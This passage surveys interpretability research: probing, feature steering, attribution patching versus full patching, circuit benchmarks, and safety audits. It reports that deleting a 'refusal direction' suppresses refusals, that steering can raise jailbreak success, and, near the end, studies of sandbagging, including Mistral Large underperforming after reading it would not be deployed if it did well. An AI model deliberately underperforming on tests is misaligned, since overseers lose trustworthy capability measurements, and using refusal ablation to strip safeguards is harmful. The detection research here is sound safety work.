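Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) made one of the first systematic comparisons in *Amnesic Probing*. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words. Probes can decode many grammatical properties from its activations, such as a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, and whether it begins a phrase. To delete a property, the researchers trained a linear probe for it and removed the probe's direction from every activation. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, this replaces $h$ with

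$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

After one direction is removed, a new probe can often still find the property along another, so *Amnesic Probing* repeated the removal until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. It then had BERT predict words from the edited representations.

When a property was deleted from BERT's representations, the damage to its predictions had little to do with how accurately a probe could decode that property. Probes could tell fairly well where phrases begin and end, but deleting this information made almost no difference, while deleting part-of-speech information did a lot of harm. As a control, the researchers compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted most of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. Deletion also removes anything else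 that lies along the same directions, so even a large drop in performance doesn't prove that BERT uses the property itself.

A more recent example concerns latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of text. One of them, Coconut, repeatedly feeds its last hidden vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input before it answers. Its developers tested it on puzzles that involve following links through a graph. Over successive thoughts, the model put more of its probability on nodes that lead to the target, and the developers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores many paths in parallel.

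*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeated the measurement on versions of GPT-2 small. One control went through the same staged training as Coconut but had learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so it fed nothing back. It showed the same search pattern. The researchers then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
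|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with a disrupted training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI, another latent reasoning model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without the thoughts that seemed to contain its search. On arithmetic the thoughts did matter, but how often they contained decodable correct intermediate results was a poor guide to how much they mattered. Such results could be decoded more often from the control's thoughts than from CODI's, yet removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points for the control and 16 for CODI.

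A model that can answer without its thoughts might still use them when they are available, as self-repair shows for attention heads. The researchers therefore also patched the thoughts from one graph puzzle into a run on another, and this did nothing to restore the first puzzle's answer. Finally, they amplified the directions to which the loss was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. Strong amplification changed the answers of Coconut and the control more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the thoughts have a graded influence. This conclusion seems too strong for the graph puzzles. A thought amplified that much is far off-distribution, so the result shows that these directions can affect the answer, but not that they normally do.

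### Predicting which prompts and which features matter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared passive scores with ablation on a larger scale. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that many models write before answering. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning. A sparse autoencoder identified the features active at the answer position in each run.

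Their passive scores measure how similar the two lists are. One is the cosine similarity between the two vectors of feature activations, and another is the share of all active features that appear in both runs. For the intervention, they took the set $S$ of features active in both runs and subtracted its contribution from the residual stream $r$ of the direct run. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $d_i$, the effect on the probability of the answer $\hat y$ is

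$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P\Big(\hat y \,\Big|\, r - \sum_{i\in S} a_i d_i\Big).$$

Questions with a high similarity score mostly didn't have a large $\Delta p$, so similarity was a poor substitute for this ablation. Across five models, four sets of questions and three passive scores, the rank correlations with $\Delta p$, averaged over layers, ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. The correlations tended to be higher in late layers and were negative in some early layers. Questions with above-median similarity had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

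Some of these correlations were limited by how little the effects varied. For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, the median $\Delta p$ was 1.00, the largest value possible, so the effect barely varied across half the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, the median was 0.01. The analysis also included only questions to which a model gave the same answer both times, which probably narrowed the range of similarity scores. But Gemma-2-2B on logic questions had a median effect of 0.21, which left ample room for variation in both directions, and its correlations were still only 0.10 to 0.14.

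Passive measurement also had a success in the same experiment, where the recordings were a good guide to which features matter within a single question. For Qwen3-8B on the science questions, ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.92 on average. Ablating an equal number of other active features, chosen at random, lowered it by 0.18, and ablating features whose combined contribution was about as large as that of the shared ones lowered it by 0.14.

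Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that features used in both runs have a special role. However, ablating the same number of the most strongly active features, chosen without reference to the written reasoning, worked about as well in every model and usually slightly better. So the important features for a given question could be identified from a recording, but the similarity scores barely predicted on which questions those features would be most important.

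### Features that detect and features that steer

A sparse autoencoder feature's activation depends on what earlier layers have computed. Steering adds the feature's direction to the residual stream, so its effect depends on what later layers do with that direction. For instance, a feature that is active on all Portuguese text might help later layers look up the meanings of Portuguese words. Steering with it in an English conversation would not necessarily make the model write in Portuguese.

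In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave every feature two scores. The input score measures how well a feature describes the text that activates it. The output score, which requires a small intervention, measures whether amplifying the feature makes related words more likely. Features rarely scored high on both. Discarding those with low output scores made steering work two to three times as well, which made it competitive with methods that use labelled data.

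Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested feature selection without that filter in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They asked ten AI agents to find features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text and tax filings, among the 131,072 features of a layer in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test texts and see which features were active on them, but they couldn't try steering, so they had to choose a steering feature from passive data alone.

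The best agent's features distinguished texts almost as well as reference features selected by experts. A text about the concept had roughly a 96% chance of activating the agent's feature more strongly than an unrelated or merely similar text did, compared with over 99% for the experts' feature. The gap was much wider for steering. A language model rated how strongly the steered output expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with doing nothing or adding a random direction, the best agent's features raised this rating by 1.26 points and the experts' features by 2.31.

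That comparison favours the experts, because some of their features came from a public list of features already known to steer. Even those features, which were nearly perfect detectors, achieved little more than half of the possible increase. Detection and steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 across the ten agents, though this may only mean that the better agents were better at both.

Recordings can lead to features that steer. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 stages of a small model's training on mathematics problems, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The training rewarded correct answers in a required format. The features whose average activation grew most were active on line breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols that mark off formulas. The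 researchers then added these features to the original model, in the second-to-last layer or thereabouts (layer 27 in a 28-layer network):

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, steered at strength 20 | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
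| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at the right strength reproduced the main effect of training, and steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. Doubling that strength made the model useless, so the recordings were enough to find good directions but not to choose the steering strength.

Du and colleagues also used recordings to pick a set of features for arithmetic reasoning. One criterion was that the features were active in the original model's rare correct solutions. Ablating this set in the trained model lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. The passive choice was therefore a good guide to ablation but a poor one to steering, since forcing the same features on in the original model gained only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from training.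 They suspect that the features are part of a computation that has to continue from step to step, and that a fixed push can't start it.

The arithmetic features, which were necessary on another task, were also active on logical deduction problems, but ablating them there made almost no difference.

### Differences between average activations

The best-known success is the refusal direction, the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues tested such a direction in 13 models. Deleting it at every layer and token position suppressed refusals, and adding it induced them. The deletion used the same formula as amnesic probing.

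Steering with the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts has a natural size, because adding the full difference to the activations on harmless prompts moves their average exactly to the average for harmful prompts. Individual activations may still have unusual values, but the shift is not arbitrarily large, as a hundredfold amplification would be.

Finding the refusal direction also involved intervention. Subtracting average activations narrowed a vast space of possible directions to one candidate for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues then tested the candidates and kept the one that best removed refusals when deleted and caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

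Other directions also affect refusals, but the refusal direction has been useful for predicting the effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for seemingly unrelated behaviours can change how often jailbreaks succeed. The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the size of the change, and computing it requires no intervention.

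The same method gave a less clear result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a direction by taking Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average activation before it disagreed with a user and subtracting its average activation before it agreed. Most tests of such a direction check only whether sycophantic agreement falls. Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats", or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

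Without steering, the model agreed with both sides of seven topics at an average rate of 93%. Steering cut this by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct factual statements, which started at 96%, by 14%. The direction reduced agreement in general, and sycophantic agreement was much easier to reduce. A test that used only false statements would have missed this side effect because the model already rejected them.

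Buchan then checked whether the activations distinguish the two kinds of agreement. They do vary along different directions, with an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when the same activations were split at random. The steering direction was about equally aligned with both sets of directions, so this difference didn't explain why one kind of agreement fell so much further than the other. Buchan concludes that it may be possible to read a distinction from activations without being able to control it by changing them. A simpler explanation may be that the activations differ because of the topics, not the kind of agreement. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, while the factual ones included the shape of the Earth and the safety of vaccines.

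A much simpler passive measure did predict the effects of steering. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's rates of agreement with the two sides, which is high only if the model agrees with both. Across the 25 topics, this rate correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering. For 12 new topics, predictions made before steering correlated at 0.84 with the measured effects. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, since agreement with a statement that the model already rejects cannot fall further. For a question about the ethics of zoos, the model usually agreed with both sides, so the predicted effect was 72%, but the actual effect was only 24%.

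These results come from one model and mostly from one style of prompt, which asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any steering, but the side effect was worse. Steering at half the original strength reduced agreement with correct facts by 30%, compared with 3% under the casual prompt. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering at full strength barely worked.

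### The causal inner product

Steering along a direction that separates two groups of activations can affect several concepts at once if the concepts' directions overlap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) derives a way to correct for this overlap at the end of the network.

Let $\lambda$ be the vector that the network multiplies by its final matrix, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the row of that matrix for token $y$. The logit of $y$ is $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

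$$\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

Suppose that all pairs of words that differ only in gender differ along the same direction, $g_1$, and that pairs such as "king" and its French translation "roi" differ along $g_2$. Then $\lambda\cdot g_1$ measures gender, so $g_1$ is the direction of a linear probe for gender. Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda$ changes the gender log-odds by $v\cdot g_1$ and the language log-odds by $v\cdot g_2$, up to scale. To change gender without changing language, $v\cdot g_2$ must be zero. The probe direction $v = g_1$ meets this condition only if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal.

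The proposed steering vector is $v = \Sigma^{-1} g_1$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors $\gamma(y)$ over the whole vocabulary. To see why it works, suppose that every output vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, apart from a constant. Suppose also that the weights are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and that there are as many independent directions as dimensions. If $G$ has the concept directions as its columns and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the variances of the weights, then $\Sigma = GDG^\top$ and

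$$G^\top\Sigma^{-1}G = D^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is diagonal, so $g_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}g_1 = 0$. Park and colleagues call $g_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}g_1$ the causal inner product of the two concepts.

In a made-up two-dimensional case, let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with weights of variance 1. Adding the probe direction $(1, 0)$ to $\lambda$ raises the gender log-odds by 1 but also raises the language log-odds by 0.6. The corrected vector $(1, -0.75)$ still raises the gender log-odds by 1 but leaves the language log-odds unchanged, since $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

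This method multiplies by the inverse covariance of the vocabulary's output vectors, which anyone with the weights can compute without running any prompts. Stein's lemma also used an inverse covariance to separate correlated activations, but that covariance described activations across inputs. Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with word pairs for a range of concepts. Unrelated concepts were mostly close to orthogonal, as the theory requires, and steering changed the intended concept with little effect on others.

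The result links a passive measurement to a specific intervention, but only under strong assumptions. The concept must show up as a consistent difference between words, and the weights of different concepts must be uncorrelated when every token in the vocabulary counts equally. Steering must also happen right before the final matrix. Sycophancy has no obvious word pairs, and Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, so the vector's effect depends on how the later layers transform it.

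### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability should also aim to predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input, and that a correlation is good enough for this if it predicts correctly. They reject the assumption, used so far in this section, that a correlation is only an estimate of what an intervention would show. They point to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. An anaesthetist can use this link even though dyeing a patient's hair would not affect their tolerance.

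The experiment used 270 small transformers trained on the parenthesis task also found in *Patterning*, where a network can learn to check either the order of the parentheses (Nested) or only their totals (Equal-Count). All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Strings of the kind omitted from training again showed which rule each model had learned.

To predict which models would mostly follow Nested on the new strings, the researchers used only attention patterns on ordinary strings. They looked for heads that track violations, the positions by which a string has had more closing than opening parentheses. A head qualified if its attention from the end of the string separated violations from all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Single-layer models had no such heads and never learned Nested. Among the 180 models with two or three layers,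 96% of those with a qualifying head mostly followed Nested on the new strings. Of all the models that mostly followed Nested on those strings, 68% had a qualifying head.

Only 2% of the two-layer models leaned clearly towards Equal-Count, and the 96% would be weaker evidence if nearly every model followed Nested. But the relationship also held among the three-layer models taken separately, whose behaviour varied widely.

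A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce a question that starts with the main verb's "does". The training examples also fitted the simpler rule of moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first. The predictor was whether a model had an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76% generalised by sentence structure, and 85% of the models that generalised this way had such a head.

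The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In the question task, this left the models' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged. In the parenthesis task, the effect depended on the type of head. Models whose heads attended to violations followed Nested less after the ablation, as expected. Models whose heads attended to violations only if the string ended in one, and otherwise to the remaining positions, followed Nested *more*. Heads of this second type predicted that a model would follow Nested even though they made it less likely to do so, and they were by far the more common type on ordinary strings.

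Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. Either way, confounding doesn't prevent the heads from indicating the behaviour. If learning the rule produces both the heads and the behaviour, the heads are a reliable sign of the behaviour without causing it. Removing them to make a model abandon the rule, however, would be misleading.

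Ablation on familiar data wasn't a dependable guide to new data either. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this drop correlated at just 0.24 with the effect on the new strings. This strengthens the argument for judging a measurement by how well it predicts. However, Jing Huang and colleagues found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) that features with a causal role predicted a model's errors on new kinds of input better than features without one.

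This kind of prediction requires many models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known, and the next model has to come from the same population. A change to the training recipe could break the link between the heads and the rule, and no one could tell from the correlation. Someone who has the new inputs can also run the model on them directly. The approach would be most valuable for inputs that are hard to produce or think of, but these experiments didn't test that case.

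### What separates matches from mismatches

These studies can't be combined into an overall rate of agreement, because each chose its own components and interventions, and studies that search many candidate directions usually report only the best one. The mismatches still have recognisable causes.

One reason activation statistics can fail to predict the effects of steering is that they describe the computation up to a component, while steering tests the computation after it. The causal inner product avoids this problem because only a matrix multiplication separates the steered vector from the logits. Du and colleagues' formatting features were also close to the output. But steering late in the network doesn't always work. In Buchan's model, activations at layer 24 still predicted whether the model would agree (AUC 0.72), but steering there had a negligible effect. Layer 8 gave both the best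 prediction (AUC 0.81) and the strongest steering.

To be informative, a validation of an activation statistic must also vary the same thing as the intended use. For example, activation strength can rank the features within one prompt but fail to rank different prompts. A head can help predict which rule a network has learned even if it doesn't help predict the effect of ablating that head.

Ablation also differs from steering in that it can reveal a single part of a computation, because the computation fails if it loses any part it needs. Steering with that part alone succeeds only if the other parts are already in place. In Du and colleagues' study, the original model could often produce a correct answer without the required format, so steering it towards the format was enough. The same model could not sustain the arithmetic computation, and supplying some of the computation's features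 didn't help much.

A direction can also be given a more specific label than its data supports. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between average activations for agreeing and disagreeing, and it did reduce agreement. It failed only as a direction for sycophancy, because the averages didn't separate sycophantic agreement from correct agreement. Including correct agreement in the test revealed this with little extra work.

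The refusal direction and the steering features of Arad and colleagues both passed a trial intervention before anyone relied on them. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench had no such trial, and most of their shortfall was in steering rather than detection. A passive statistic doesn't have to predict an effect precisely to be useful for screening, as long as it puts a good candidate on a list short enough to test.

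## Gradient estimates checked against full patching

Gradients can also produce a short list of components to test. They avoid confounding but describe only very small changes, so comparing gradient estimates with real patches should isolate the error from treating the network as linear.

### A first-order approximation to a patch

Suppose a component has activation $a$ on the prompt that the network is running and $a+\delta$ on the prompt that supplies the patch. Patching changes the output of interest from $M(a)$ to $M(a+\delta)$, and a Taylor expansion gives

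$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \cdots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvatures. Attribution patching keeps the first term, the activation difference times the gradient, and drops the rest. It needs two ordinary runs to record the activations and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all components at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

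The higher-order terms that attribution patching drops can be much larger than the linear term it keeps. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by $s$, the softmax gives the first token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Let $s$ be 6 on one prompt and −6 on the other, and let the output equal this weight. Patching the second prompt's value of $s$ into the first lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.002. But the softmax is saturated at $s=6$, where its slope is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.03.

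Two corrections are common. One adds the curvature term. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

| Estimate | Predicted change in the output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at $s=6$ | −0.030 |
| Gradient and curvature at $s=6$ | −0.206 |
| Average of five gradients between −6 and 6 | −0.984 |
| Actual patch | −0.995 |

The gradient can also overestimate the effect on the same curve. At $s = 0$ the slope is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for moving $s$ to 6 is an increase of 1.5 in the weight, but the actual increase is about 0.5.

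Some measures of the output make the gradient estimate useless for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where all its gradients are zero.

### Agreement by component type and model size

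Nanda compared gradient estimates with full patching in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most whole layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. Gradient estimates are most reliable for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, whereas one head contributes only a small part of the total. Nanda suspects that the first MLP mostly extends the representation of individual tokens, which changes abruptly from one token to another.

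Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. In a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by full patching. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. However, an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which would give a slope of about one half even if both sets of scores had the same spread. The slope is therefore better evidence of scatter than of consistent exaggeration. But for the outliers they examined, the output did level off on the way to the patched value, so the gradient overestimated the effect.

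*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Over 100 name-completion prompts, attribution patching of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with full patching. A few very inaccurate estimates, such as those for the first MLP, could account for much of this, because outliers strongly affect this kind of correlation. The paper's own method raised the correlation to 0.956 with similar compute, and it also outperformed attribution patching in seven other models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the backward pass, it treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Because it holds attention weights constant, it misses any effect that works by changing where a later head attends, as in the softmax example.

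Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested more models and tasks. They took the five components with the largest patching effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of the true effects:

| Model | Completing a name | Choosing a later year | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M parameters) | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
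| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The error depends more on the task than on model size. Zhang and Wang then added the curvature term, splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the error from 20% to 4% on names but only from 53% to 49% on facts.

The errors on facts are hard to explain by the linear approximation alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction left an error of 40.7%, and integrated gradients with ten steps left 40.6%. Both methods should approach the true patching effect as the number of steps grows, yet they agreed with each other but not with the patching result. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the patches differed in some other way.

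Agreement also depends on whether the researcher measures a neuron's value before or after its activation function. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by 56–67% for values before the function but only by 2–7% for values after it. Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the network's nearly linear response after the activation function.

### Components that the gradient misses

Patching every component on the short list reveals any overestimates, but an underestimated component may never get onto the list. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore counted how many runs it takes to find and confirm the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching was more efficient than all the alternatives they tried, including patching random groups of components, but it missed some important components.

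The first problem was saturated attention. They fixed it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which took less compute than two extra runs. This would give the right answer in the softmax example, because nothing comes after the attention weight.

The second was cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers, which self-repair can cause. Suppose these effects are 1.00 and −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the negative effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues recomputed the estimates with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaged their absolute values. This breaks up the cancellation but takes a backward pass for every layer. They found this less useful when averaging over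 many prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

Even with both fixes, the list may be incomplete. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the effects still missing. They tested only the ranking of components, not the accuracy of the estimated effects.

Zhang and Wang argue that such local fixes can't be enough, because most of the error comes from the rest of the network. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence against correcting neurons one at a time, but not against recomputing attention weights, which their comparison of methods left out.

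In one example, from the name task in GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest patching effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher patching only the top 20 in that ranking would have missed it. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th. The ratio of the curvature term to the first-order estimate also gives a warning sign. It was 1.32 for this head and would be about 6 in the softmax example. Across 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The correction doesn't help with a unit that is completely cut off, because its gradient and curvature are both zero.

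A few real patches can reduce the remaining error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in one GPT-2 example. A component's error also tended to have the same sign across prompts, so averaging over prompts didn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues used real patches to measure the errors on some calibration prompts, then subtracted each component's typical error from its average estimate on new prompts. For factual recall in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. Using the calibration patches without the gradients gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the combined method.

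### From single effects to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to pick out a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. They usually test whether the circuit is faithful by running the network on a normal prompt while replacing the activation on every connection outside the circuit with its activation from a corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the network still gives its usual answer.

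*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this test to six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. For subject–verb agreement, circuits chosen by attribution patching failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the method scored the essential connection from the input to the first MLP too low. Integrated gradients with five steps avoided this failure, and its scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching on every task. Surprisingly, its total error was not consistently lower than that of attribution patching. The improvement came from ranking the few most important connections more accurately.

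Full patching didn't always produce the best circuits. On the names task, when all three methods used the same logit difference, circuits from full patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. But when the task was to name a word's category, a version of integrated gradients did better than full patching. Each patch tests one connection with the others intact, so the scores may not predict what happens when thousands of connections change together.

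### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned the faithfulness test into a public benchmark with four language models. Let $m$ be the network's preference for the correct answer, measured as a difference in logits. For a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, faithfulness is

$$f_k = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole network}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

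The benchmark has two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f_k$ over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average of $|1-f_k|$, and 0 is best. These are some of the CMD results, with a last column for a network whose circuit is known:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) |
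|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
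| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients with a varying input did best on average across both scores. The other version of integrated gradients, plain attribution patching of connections, and a method that learns which connections to keep were competitive. Scoring whole components did poorly, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections, which makes a small circuit impossible.

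A good CMD in MIB shows that a method's ranking predicts the result of one large joint intervention, using one choice of corrupted prompts. MIB doesn't test how well a gradient reproduces a patch. A method that reproduced every patch perfectly would get the same scores as real patching, including 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that real patching did badly there because they had to run it on fewer examples and because it scores each connection separately.

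Information flow routes is the only method in the table, apart from random scores, that uses neither gradients nor interventions. It selects a connection if the vector leaving one component closely resembles the vector entering the next. It beat random scores in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task but did worse in the other three, including the names task in Llama-3.1-8B. This is direct evidence that this passive measure can't replace the benchmark's intervention, although a different one might do better.

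Later entries have mostly improved the CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team raised it from 1.85 to 2.43 for names in GPT-2 small by combining several methods. Another team in the competition discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores through training, then reached the highest average CPR.

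A high CPR can be misleading, because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. If $f_k$ is 2 at every size, the CPR is high, at 2, but the CMD is 1, the same as for a circuit that recovers nothing. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, attributes most of Matryoshka's lead on MIB to this overshoot. On that paper's own tasks, Matryoshka had the best CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD. Overshoot may not matter to someone looking for the parts that support an answer, but an auditor who wants to know how the network behaves should prefer a low CMD.

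### Networks with known circuits

Faithfulness can't show whether a method has found the right circuit, because different circuits may preserve the same answers. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with 86 small transformers whose circuits are known. For 85 of them, the researchers compiled short programs into transformers, then trained new networks whose heads and MLPs had to play the same roles. The other implements a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

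MIB includes one such network, also for completing names. AUC measures how well a method ranks the true circuit's connections above the others. Integrated gradients with varying activations scored highest, at 0.81. Information flow routes scored 0.71, the same as the other version of integrated gradients. This shows that a passive measure can locate a circuit about as well as a gradient method in at least one network.

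Real patching scored only 0.28. Too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, so this result suggests a systematic problem, such as scoring connections separately or the way the scores were turned into a ranking. A single network can't show how common the problem is. Networks trained to contain a tidy circuit may also lack the backup components and cancelling effects that make gradients unreliable in ordinary language models. Even here the reference answer depends on interventions, since the InterpBench training method swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the weights until the network responds as the intended circuit would.

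## What each kind of measurement contributes to a safety audit, and its cost

A safety audit looks for faults that nobody has found in a model, so the auditor usually has no right answer to check against. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a known fault, much as InterpBench trains models to have known circuits. They then ask people or programs to find the fault without telling them what it is. Some of these experiments used passive measurements and interventions on the same models, and both kinds of evidence misled auditors. A passive signal can come from something other than the fault, and an intervention can cause behaviour the model would not otherwise have shown.

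### Adding noise to find withheld abilities

Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to look too weak to be dangerous. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) look for it by randomly changing the model's weights. This should make a model that isn't sandbagging perform worse. A sandbagging model has to find the right answer and also avoid giving it, and a little noise may disrupt the avoidance first, which would improve its score.

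They added Gaussian noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, with five random draws, and ran the test at every setting. They then computed

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

Models told to answer wrongly had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3, while the same models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14 when told to do their best. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. In one case, Mistral Large was not told to fail but read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved only two thirds of 30 arithmetic word problems, while two noisy versions of it solved all 30.

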